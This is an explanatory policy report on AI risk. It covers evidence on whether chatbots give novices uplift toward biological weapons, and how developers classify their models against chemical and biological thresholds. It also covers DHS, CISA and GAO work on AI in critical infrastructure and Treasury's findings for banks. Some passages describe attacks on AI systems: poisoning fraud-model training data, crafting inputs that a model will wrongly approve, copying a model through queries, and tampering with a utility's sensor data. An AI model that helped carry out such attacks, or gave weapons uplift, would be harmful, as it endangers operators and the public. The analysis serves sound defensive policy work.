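Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues published within days of each other, and their results appear to conflict because the first study tested computer-based tasks and the second tested laboratory work. A correct answer from the model nearly completes a computer-based task. In the laboratory, a person also has to recognize wrong answers and have the manual skill to carry out correct ones. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

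The effect of AI also depends on the user's skill, since an expert can ask sharper questions and discard bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists mostly gain speed and breadth, while people from neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a trial that Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on average for their plans, against 0.37 for those without, though no plan was fully workable. There appears to be no published trial of experts doing laboratory work with AI. CWMD had expected AI to help people at every level of skill, but the evidence is weakest for experts, who would start closest to being able to make a weapon.

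*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the conversations between the trial's participants and their chatbots. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held them back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to today's models. However, more accurate advice does not guarantee that more beginners would succeed, and only another trial could show whether they would.

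A finding about chatbots is weak evidence about biological design tools, and vice versa. But the distinction is weakening because AI agents can now operate specialized software themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such agents did better than the median expert on some DNA design and laboratory automation tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. Like most government findings so far, this one covers what a model can write but not what a person can then do with it.

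### How developers classify their own models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, they did so because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Since July 2025 OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry, a label for models that might give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon.

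Anthropic had taken a similar step that May. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave this level of uplift, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3. A press report reproduced on the Longterm Wiki says these protections are meant for a model that could "substantially increase" the ability of someone with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or use such weapons.

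Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The notes *CB Threat Models* describe CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, has the same protections as Opus 5, and Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities too.

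A company that "treats" a model as dangerous has decided to protect it as if it were, often because its tests could not show otherwise, so the label does not prove that the model is dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that the beginners used in the laboratory trial. They gained little from any of the models, but the trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds. It therefore could not rule out the help that Anthropic was worried about, and its result is compatible with the label.

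The labels are also self-reported. The companies choose the thresholds, run or commission most of the tests, and interpret the results. They have a commercial reason to place a model below a threshold that would delay its release, and perhaps some reason to advertise how powerful it is. They can also change the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher threshold.

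Outsiders can check some of the reasoning. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's judgment that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not reach CB-2, and noted how much that judgment depended on evaluations run by people. The latest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. Human trials are more realistic than automated ones, but they are slow, expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat.

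### The case for less worry, and for more

The skeptics' best argument is that an attack takes many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that an attacker must find materials, produce the agent, keep it stable, test it and release it. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance. She thinks AI helps substantially with research and planning, but the rest is physical work that depends on equipment and years of practice. The laboratory trial covered only a small part of that work, with a virus simpler than influenza, and more than nine in ten participants still failed. Would-be attackers are also scarce. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don’t want to do terrorism".

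Olvera's arithmetic is right. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to work, the overall chance of success would only double, from 0.8% to about 1.6%. But if AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to about 8%. Her conclusion therefore depends on AI continuing to help with only a few of the steps. It also assumes that a failure ends the attempt, whereas a patient attacker could try a failed step again.

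Those who are more worried point to the number of people who can now get expert advice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if enough malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, told TIME that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make bioweapons failed.

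Some scientists who test chatbots for AI companies have been alarmed by the answers. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn’t thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Their reply would be stronger with a comparison between their models and a search engine. Relman's account is also limited, because an expert's alarm at an answer does not show what a beginner could do with it.

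SecureBio's scientists also doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too heavily on people lacking those skills. The laboratory trial gives this view some support that doesn't depend on AI. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The later tasks were much harder than expected, which supports Olvera. On the DNA task, the 2025 models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, a kind of mistake that Rodriguez and colleagues found newer models making less often.

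## How did agencies assess AI in the 16 infrastructure sectors?

In January 2024, the nine sector risk management agencies sent DHS 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. The assessments covered how operators used AI or might use it, the risks, and ways to reduce them. CISA then looked for patterns across the sectors and found that operators had mostly added AI to work that was already partly automated, and that the agencies expected attackers to use AI to improve their existing hacking methods. Most of what CISA described is ordinary operational risk. The public accounts of its findings contain no analysis of how a failure might spread from one sector to another, although that is probably how a local failure would become a disaster.

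GAO read all 17 assessments for its report *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), but did not link specific findings to particular sectors because the assessments may contain sensitive information. CISA's findings appear at the start of the safety guidelines that DHS published in April 2024.

### Who wrote the assessments

CISA led nine of the 17 assessments: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, nuclear, and elections. Other parts of DHS shared the work on government facilities and transportation. The remaining six came from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury. The Department of Agriculture worked with the Food and Drug Administration on the food assessment.

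Elections belong to the government facilities sector, but voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places had their own assessment. DHS took part in 11 assessments, covering ten full sectors and elections, so MeriTalk's figure of 11 sectors seems to count elections as a sector.

CISA also wrote the template for the assessments and analyzed the results. It was reviewing much of its own work, which makes GAO's outside audit more valuable.

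Independent regulatory agencies also contributed, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, though the 2023 order had only encouraged them to. GAO's count of 17 includes only the nine lead agencies' submissions.

### The template and the timetable

On 6 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order, CISA held a workshop with officials from the sector agencies on risks that cross sectors. CISA used the discussion to write guidance on types of AI risk and how to reduce them. It also gave the agencies a template with sections for their method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and possible remedies.

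GAO's dates for the template are inconsistent. It says in one place that CISA provided the template in December 2023, but it dates the document itself to November and elsewhere refers to DHS's "November 2023 guidance and template". CISA's meeting agenda *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Template Feedback Discussion* (2023) shows that the communications sector met on 4 December to discuss feedback on the template, so a version must have existed by then. Two days later, CISA went through the template with the sectors it manages, according to the agenda for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Workshop* (2024), which it posted the next month. The guidance on risk types is dated December. Most likely, CISA drafted the template in November, took comments in early December, and gave the agencies both documents that month.

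The template review came less than eight weeks before the deadline, and that time included the holidays. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes a statement that CISA was grateful for industry's feedback, "particularly in light of the quick timelines."

Agencies did not have to use the template, but most told GAO they had followed CISA's materials. They reviewed published literature and consulted their sector coordinating councils, private bodies that represent owners and operators. Of the 18 councils that answered GAO's questions on this, 17 said their agency had asked for their views.

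Companies are a sensible place to start because they know what they have installed. They may be less forthcoming about what has gone wrong, and GAO mentions no tests of the AI systems themselves. CISA officials told GAO that they had little historical data and had therefore focused on learning how sectors used AI and collecting information about the risks of those uses. The template lacked a section on likelihood, an omission GAO later criticized.

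### Three categories of risk

CISA divided the risks into three categories, according to how the trouble starts.

The category "attacks using AI" covers the use of AI to plan, automate or scale up physical attacks or cyberattacks. For example, an attacker might use a chatbot to write convincing messages that trick a dam's staff into revealing how its controls work.

"Attacks targeting AI systems" are attacks on an infrastructure operator's own AI. For example, someone might tamper with a water utility's sensor data so that its AI adds the wrong dose of a chemical.

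"Failures in AI design and implementation" can happen without an attacker. For example, a railway might install an AI system to inspect its tracks without testing it on snow-covered rails, and the system might then miss a crack in winter.

CISA kept these categories when it revised the template in August 2024. DHS used them again that November in a framework on responsibilities for AI in infrastructure, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

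The scheme's main advantage is that it includes accidents, which a security agency could easily have neglected. Dark Reading's *Feds*, a news report on the federal work, judged failures of design and implementation "far more likely to cause headaches" than attacks on AI systems. That is plausible, because any operator with AI can make a mistake, while an attack also needs someone with a motive and the skill to carry it out. But the categories only sort risks by type. A confused customer service chatbot and a control system that blacks out a city could both be failures of design, so an operator cannot use the label to decide which to worry about.

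### An illustration: forecasting demand for electricity

This invented example shows how the categories apply to a single system. A grid operator has to balance supply and demand constantly, but some power plants need hours to start, so the operator uses AI to forecast the next day's demand and then decides which plants to have ready. One evening the AI forecasts a peak of 30,000 megawatts, and the operator arranges for 32,000 to leave a margin. The actual peak is 33,000. If the operator can't buy the missing 1,000 megawatts elsewhere, it has to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

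An attack on the AI system could cause this shortage. For example, an intruder could alter the temperature readings used in the forecast so that the AI predicts a mild day when a heat wave is coming.

A design failure could produce the same shortage, for example if the developer trained the AI on ten years of weather that never included such a heat wave. The operator sees the same wrong number in both cases and may need days to work out whether anyone tampered with the data. Checking the readings against a second source would help against the intruder, but it would not fix a model whose training data included no extreme heat.

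An intruder could use AI to attack an operator even if the operator's forecasts were perfect. The intruder could use a chatbot to write an email that looks as if it comes from the operator's weather service, get an engineer to type in a password, and use it to reach the controls and shut down equipment. Staff training and stronger login checks might prevent this attack, but better forecasting software would not.

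The categories can also overlap. An intruder who uses a chatbot to get the password and then alters the temperature data is both using AI in an attack and attacking an AI system.

### What CISA found across the sectors

DHS reported that the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories. The category counts that GAO gives add up to exactly 150.

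| Category | Uses identified | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | 22 | Getting a clearer picture of operations |
| Performance optimization | 22 | Making a supply chain more efficient |
| Automation of operations | 21 | Data entry |
| Event detection | 19 | Spotting an unusual heart rate |
| Forecasting | 16 | Sales projections |
| Research and development | 14 | Developing new products |
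| Systems planning | 14 | Designing computer networks |
| Customer service automation | 10 | Answering common questions |
| Modeling and simulation | 7 | Simulating car traffic |
| Physical security | 5 | Surveillance systems |

These counts cover the uses that agencies listed and don't show how many operators had adopted each one. Performance optimization is joint first in the table, but Industrial Cyber quotes the guidelines as putting optimization among the uses with "relatively lower levels of current AI adoption", along with forecasting, modeling and simulation. CISA attributed this to their more uncertain outputs or more complex logic. The grid forecast in the illustration would therefore have been among the less common uses in early 2024.

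Operators had mainly used AI for tasks that were already partly automated, and the agencies expected it to take on more complex functions later. This is somewhat reassuring, because an operator that has already automated a task probably has some experience handling failures of that automation. This reassurance may not last, since most assessments reported rising adoption.

The most common uses involved predictive AI, which estimates or classifies something from data, such as whether a machine is about to break down. CISA expected that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, might change this in later assessments. That change would also affect the risks, because a system that can produce almost any text is harder to test than one that can only output "alarm" or "no alarm."

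The agencies "consistently" saw AI as a way for adversaries to "expand and enhance" their current cyber methods. They also thought AI could help operators with cyber defense and with long-standing problems in logistics, quality control and physical security. In the public accounts, CISA does not estimate whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the guidelines the agency's "first-of-its-kind cross-sector analysis of AI-specific risks". That description is fair, but the findings are general enough that a well-informed person could have guessed most of them. Their main value is probably that agencies with very different responsibilities reached similar conclusions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA led about half of the assessments and most agencies worked from the same materials.

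### How a local failure could spread

The shortage in the grid example would soon affect other sectors. Water utilities need electricity to run their pumps. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel from depots that also need power. Mobile phone towers have batteries, but these eventually run down, and the crews restoring the electricity need their phones, so losing phone service can prolong the outage.

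Failures can also spread through a shared supplier. Industrial Cyber notes that operators do not always design or develop the AI they use. If ten grid operators buy the same forecasting model, and it underestimates demand in extreme heat, all ten may run short on the same afternoon and be unable to buy power from one another as they normally could.

AI may also perform worst during a crisis. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, which go beyond what their training assumed. It recommends that operators limit what these systems can do on their own, with the form of human oversight depending on the task and how serious a failure would be. The paper doesn't measure how often such problems occur, but its argument is plausible because large cascades are rare and give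 models few examples to learn from.

CISA identified AI uses and risks that many sectors had in common, but the findings that GAO and Industrial Cyber relay do not cover how a failure in one sector would affect the others. CISA may have examined this in parts of its analysis that it did not publish. However, it improved its template in August 2024 to address cross-sector risks more fully, which suggests that the first round had not covered them well.

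CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that companies had established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but nothing comparable for AI. It suggested that the sectors consider setting up a central body to analyze AI safety and security together. Such a body could notice that ten operators were reporting trouble with the same model, a pattern each might miss alone.

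### Catastrophe or ordinary trouble?

The agencies' assessments mostly cover ordinary problems. Losing critical infrastructure is debilitating by definition, so the subject includes some very bad outcomes, but much of what the agencies listed is mundane, such as data entry and customer questions. The published findings contain no estimate of possible deaths and no account of a long national blackout. One agency's assessment did recommend backup systems and a kill switch in case someone compromised an AI system, so that agency had at least considered serious failures.

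The finding about cyberattacks has the gravest implications. In February 2024, soon after the agencies had submitted their assessments, the US government and its partners warned that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were trying to position themselves inside infrastructure networks, ready to attack in a major crisis or a conflict with the United States. If AI helped such a group break into many more networks at once, the group could do damage on a national scale with existing methods, so the agencies' prediction of better versions of familiar attacks is still cause for concern. There is no estimate of how much AI would add to the threat, a gap also found in CWMD's report on weapons.

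Starting from a list of AI uses also steered the agencies toward everyday risks, because most uses of AI are mundane. In the same month as the order, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, published *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023). The paper instead proposed defining which consequences would be unacceptable before deciding whether to use AI in a critical function.

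Starting with the functions a sector cannot do without would have put the grid's control room well ahead of the chatbot that answers billing questions. It would also have depended less on scarce data about AI, since engineers already know what those functions are. But this approach can miss systems that look harmless, such as a billing chatbot whose connection to the company's network gives an intruder a way in. The agencies also had only 90 days, which gave them a practical reason to start with a list of AI uses, and all 17 assessments provided one.

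## Why could the sector assessments not say how large the risks were?

Almost none of the 17 sector assessments estimated how likely a harmful event was, so DHS could not tell which of the listed risks were large and which were small. GAO reported this in December 2024 and attributed it partly to the guidance DHS had given the agencies. The agencies could not have calculated exact probabilities for most AI disasters, because there was little or no record of such events. But they could still have given rough ranges and explained their reasoning, which would have been more useful than leaving likelihood out.

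### How GAO graded the assessments

GAO picked six activities that it considered the foundation of any assessment of AI risk, based on federal guidance that included documents from DHS, the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It checked the list with experts, including some at DHS, and its staff then compared each assessment with it. An assessment "fully" addressed an activity if it covered every element and "partially" addressed it if it covered at least one.

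| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact) | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

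The agencies described risks well but were poor at judging how large they were. Most assessments covered threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one estimated any likelihoods. Even that one must have lacked some other element, since no assessment was rated as fully identifying risks.

The assessments often left it unclear which risk a measure was meant to reduce. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. Another listed measures against attacks that use AI without linking them to specific risks. GAO attributed this partly to the fact that the assessments did not give a level of risk. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a company needs the level of risk to decide which measure to pay for first, but it can match staff training to fraudulent emails without knowing how common the emails are.

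GAO checked whether each element was present, not whether the agencies had judged the threats correctly, so an agency that made up its likelihoods could have scored higher than one that honestly left them blank.

### What the level of risk adds

The simplest way to work out the level of risk is to multiply the harm by its likelihood.

A hypothetical railway uses one AI system to assign crews to trains and another to inspect its tracks. The first might leave trains without crews, forcing the railway to cancel them. The second might miss a cracked rail, which could cause a train to derail in a town.

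| | Crew failure | Missed crack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $2 million | $200 million |
| Best estimate of the chance in a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Level of risk (harm × chance) | $1 million a year | $200,000 a year |
| Plausible range for the chance | 40% to 60% | 0.01% to 2% |
| Resulting range for the level of risk | $0.8 million to $1.2 million a year | $20,000 to $4 million a year |

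With the best estimates of likelihood included, the risk from the crew failure is five times larger than the risk from the missed crack. An assessment that left out likelihood would rank the missed crack first, because its harm is 100 times greater.

However, the railway has never had a derailment like this, so the 0.1% is little better than a guess. Its engineers think anything from 0.01% to 2% is plausible. At the bottom of that range the missed crack is a minor risk, and at the top it is about four times as large as the risk of crew failure. The railway does not know enough to rank the two risks, even though the single figures ranked them.

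The interval also helps the engineers decide what to find out. The missed crack becomes the larger risk once its probability exceeds about 0.5% a year. The engineers need only enough evidence to tell whether the probability is above or below that threshold, not an exact figure.

Multiplying likelihood by cost also leaves out some consequences. The railway could absorb a $2 million loss every other year, but a single $200 million loss might bankrupt it, and a derailment in a town could kill people. Its managers might reasonably deal with the track inspection first even if they trusted the 0.1% estimate, but they would at least know that they were paying extra to avoid a rare disaster.

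### Why the agencies left likelihood out

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that they had little data on either the uses or the risks. CISA officials warned that the shortage of historical data might continue. David Hinchman, who led the audit, said in GAO's podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that the agencies were "just starting to keep those records".

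GAO also attributed the problem to incomplete guidance from DHS. The materials that DHS gave the agencies in late 2023 did not cover likelihood, the level of risk, or how to match measures to risks, and the assessments fell short on these same points. Nearly every agency fully addressed the method, the uses of AI, and ways to reduce risk, which the template did cover.

That pattern suggests that the guidance mattered more than the deadline, since the agency that gave a likelihood had the same 90 days as the others. But better guidance would not have produced any data. If DHS had only added a box for likelihood, some agencies would probably have filled it with guesses.

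The omission is odd because DHS had long described risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. CISA officials acknowledged to GAO that there was room for improvement.

### What the August 2024 template fixed

CISA began revising its materials well before the audit came out. It briefed the agencies in May 2024 on the next round of assessments, held two workshops in July, and sent out new guidance and a new template in August.

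According to GAO, the new template addressed most of the gaps. CISA expanded the material on its three categories of AI risk and told agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and possible remedies. It also told them to describe consequences for their own sector, consider risks that cross sectors, and match remedies to particular uses of AI. The template provided for "quantitative" aspects of risk, such as percentages or rankings.

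It still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages and rankings, because an agency that ranks its risks without considering likelihood is probably ranking them by harm alone, and would put the railway's missed crack first. DHS's November 2024 framework on responsibilities for AI in infrastructure had the same gap. CISA officials said it covered the level of impact but not the likelihood.

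GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to close the remaining gaps, and share the updates with all nine agencies. GAO included the part about sharing because CISA had planned a November workshop for the sectors it led, and had not said whether the other agencies would get the improvements.

DHS agreed, and promised further guidance on likelihood by 31 March 2025. But the second round of assessments was due by the end of January, so agencies that met their deadline would have finished two months before the guidance arrived. DHS pointed out that agencies could work from the August template. The recommendation was still open in July 2026.

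### Can anyone give a likelihood for something that has never happened?

The agencies' best defense is that nobody could have given a reliable figure, because some of the events that matter most, such as a long blackout caused by a faulty AI system, had never happened before.

The federal guidance behind the audit is more flexible than this defense implies. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), one of GAO's sources, allows an organization to express risk in words such as "low" and "high", in numbered bands, or in actual quantities. An organization can estimate the likelihood of an accident from historical evidence, test data or "other factors", and the likelihood of an attack from the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. It should state the period each estimate covers, such as the next year, and can give a range where it is unsure. An agency could have written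 that a certain attack was unlikely in the coming year and explained why.

Such an answer would have been an improvement, but NIST points out weaknesses in it. Two experts may mean different things by "low" unless someone defines it. Bands are also too coarse for rare disasters. The lowest band on one of NIST's example scales is 0 to 15. If an agency read those numbers as percentages, it would put a 10% chance and a 1-in-10,000 chance in the same band, although the first is a thousand times greater.

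Analysts in some fields routinely make estimates for rare events. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee of outside experts found that DHS's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art. A river's flow record may cover only 50 to 100 years, but analysts still estimate the size of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years by adding geological traces of ancient floods and physical models of how water moves. The results are rough, and according to the National Research Council, uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more, is common in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards.

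A lack of precedent doesn't by itself rule out an estimate, but analysts need other evidence that bears on the event. For AI, that evidence depends a good deal on whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

A design failure, like a flood, is not deliberate, and an operator can often run tests that put an upper limit on how often it happens. Suppose the railway runs its inspection system over 1,000 rails with known cracks and the system finds every one. The engineers can then be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 1,000. This limit holds only if the test cracks resemble the real ones, and a model's behavior can also change after an update.

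### Attackers adapt

The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate than that of a flood because an attacker looks for the weakest target and may switch when defenders protect it. If a water utility secures its control panel, a criminal gang may try the billing system instead or move on to another utility. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on what defenders do, which may in turn depend on the estimate. If an agency calls an attack unlikely and a utility relaxes its security as a result, the attack becomes more likely.

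The National Research Council concluded that DHS should not calculate terrorism risk by simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, because the three affect one another. It advised DHS to look for alternatives to assigning fixed probabilities to what intelligent adversaries will do. The options included game theory, which works out each side's best response to the other, and models that update the probability of an attack as new information comes in. These methods still require assumptions about what attackers want and can do, but analysts can state the assumptions openly and change them.

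DHS had already had trouble with numbers of this kind. Its bioterrorism risk model relied on event trees, diagrams that divide an attack into successive steps and assign a probability to each branch. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a 2008 review of the model, argues that event trees alone are not enough for terrorism. The reviewers told DHS not to base decisions on the model until the problems were corrected. Two years later, the National Research Council found DHS's response too modest. The model needed many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of bioterrorism could support, and it was too complex for outsiders to check properly.

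The National Research Council committee's clearest example of false precision was a DHS index of infrastructure protection. Experts scored the fences, gates, access controls and other protections at a group of sites, and DHS averaged the scores. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, which DHS described as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee asked whether the 31% referred to expected losses, casualties or something else. It also pointed out that if each index could be wrong by 20%, the first might be 63 and the second 55, in which case the improvements would appear to have made the sites less secure.

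The committee objected to exact figures based on rough judgments and to untested models, not to discussing likelihood. It listed ways to make up for missing historical data: exercises in which experts try to defeat the defenses, detailed scenarios, and estimates from specialists. DHS had used most of them, though less consistently than the committee wanted.

### What structured expert judgment can offer

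Researchers have since tried to estimate the size of AI risks despite the poor data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, including one that disrupts infrastructure. They broke the yearly damage from each kind into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimated these parts for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and threat reports, then asked how AI would change them.

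*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for consulting experts. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, as a best guess and an interval. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set of estimates. The private first round makes it harder for one confident person to sway the rest, and the interval shows how unsure each expert is.

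In the risk models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Only nine experts took part in the human study, which covered a single scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. These simulated experts were less uncertain than the human group when the two were compared, especially about more capable AI. Simulated experts would make such estimates easier to produce, but if they are overconfident, their intervals will understate the uncertainty.

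Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers nobody should act on is still useful because it lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. This is probably the best argument for GAO's standard. Two officials who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects many small attacks and the other expects a single enormous one, and these call for different defenses.

There is also a practical reason to estimate risks even when data are poor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes scarce data and rapid change as major problems for modeling cyber risk, but also reports that insurers are pushing hard for estimates in money. An insurer has to set a price whether or not it has good data. A government with a limited budget is in a similar position, because deciding to protect hospitals before ports implies some view of the risks to each.

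Expert surveys can give estimates that go far beyond the evidence, though. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if governments and companies carried on as they were. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

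That interval is narrow for such an uncertain subject. It appears to describe how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, so adding panelists would narrow it even if they knew no more about the future than the others. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated to real frequencies. They also acknowledge that panelists may have had different harms in mind, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than a million deaths.

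The survey's 18 risk categories overlap heavily, which is another reason to treat its figures with caution. Anyone who read them as independent forecasts, with a 10% chance for each, would wrongly calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The survey is more useful as a guide to which risks experts worry about most.

### What a useful assessment could have looked like

GAO could reasonably ask agencies for a likelihood estimate with a stated period, a range and the reasons behind it, but not for a single number for every risk. It did not specify which it would accept, so an agency could have satisfied the auditors with either.

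DHS also could not have added the results into one national total. The National Research Council considered it impractical, and likely to mislead, to measure very different risks on a single scale. It was more optimistic about comparing ways to reduce risk, because one safeguard can help against several dangers. For example, manual controls at a power company are useful whether its AI fails by accident or an intruder takes it over. The company can see that without knowing which is more likely, but it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is to decide how much to spend.

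The 2023 order required new assessments every year, which would have let DHS check the agencies' estimates against what happened. An agency that expected ten serious AI failures in its sector and recorded forty would know to revise its method. A few years of these comparisons might have replaced much of the guesswork about common failures. They would have helped much less with the rarest disasters, because a sector can go ten years without one whether the true chance is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 10,000.

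## What did agencies publish about their own sectors?

DHS did not publish the 17 sector assessments that GAO audited, so outsiders have to rely on what individual agencies released about their own sectors. In March 2024 the Treasury Department reported that AI would probably give criminals an early advantage over banks, and that small banks were falling behind large ones. It also found that banks relied heavily on outside suppliers of AI, but it did not examine what would happen if a supplier shared by many banks failed. The Energy Department published a summary of its first AI assessment in April 2024, and much of its later work has gone into testing AI systems and building defenses.

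### Whom Treasury asked

Treasury also had to publish a report, separate from its sector assessment, on how financial institutions could manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. It released *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (Department of the Treasury, 2024) on 27 March, a day before the deadline. The report draws on 42 interviews from late 2023. Participants included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, along with trade associations, anti-fraud companies, and technology suppliers such as Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia.

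Only about five of the 42 outside participants Treasury lists seem to be small local banks or credit unions. That is a thin basis for findings about small banks, although the listed suppliers and trade associations also deal with them. Industry groups helped Treasury with the interviews, and one of them, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, supplied a paper that Treasury printed as an annex. Every participant said that existing US financial regulation allowed "prudent innovation", which is unsurprising because most of them are regulated companies or sell to them.

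Treasury presented the results as the participants' perceptions, not as an authoritative account of how much AI the sector used. The participants did not agree on what counted as AI. One company used the term "augmented intelligence" instead, to remind users that they still made the decisions.

### What worried the banks

The interviewees mostly expected AI to make familiar attacks faster, more convincing and easier for less skilled people to carry out, much as CISA found across all the sectors. Criminals could use AI to write fraudulent emails, alter malicious software so that security tools no longer recognize it, or search a bank's systems for flaws. Searching for flaws may be the most serious of these uses, because it could shorten the time a bank has to repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

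Most of the successful attacks up to then had worked by deceiving people. In an early case, fraudsters reportedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British subsidiary to transfer nearly $250,000. In 2024, fraudsters posing as a company's chief financial officer reportedly tricked an employee in Hong Kong into sending $25 million. Treasury thought even a live video call with a known client might no longer be enough to confirm the client's identity. It pointed banks toward stronger login methods, such as physical security keys.

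Attackers could also target banks' own AI systems. They might corrupt the data that a fraud-detection model learns from, craft a payment that the model will wrongly approve, or send the model many queries and use the answers to copy it. Treasury judged AI systems more vulnerable than ordinary software to attacks on data because they are trained and tested on data. A few of the banks had begun to study such attacks.

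Treasury expected attackers to have the advantage "at least initially", yet many of the experts it consulted thought that banks could manage most AI-related risks much like other computer risks. Both can be true, because a bank may know exactly how to repair a flaw and still do it too late. Treasury did not say how long the early advantage might last or how much it could cost. It called some broad trends, such as growing reliance on outside suppliers, "likely" or "very likely", but did not estimate the chance of any particular kind of attack. The interviews took place in late 2023, so they are a poor guide to what attackers can do with the models of 2026.

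### Large banks, small banks and fraud data

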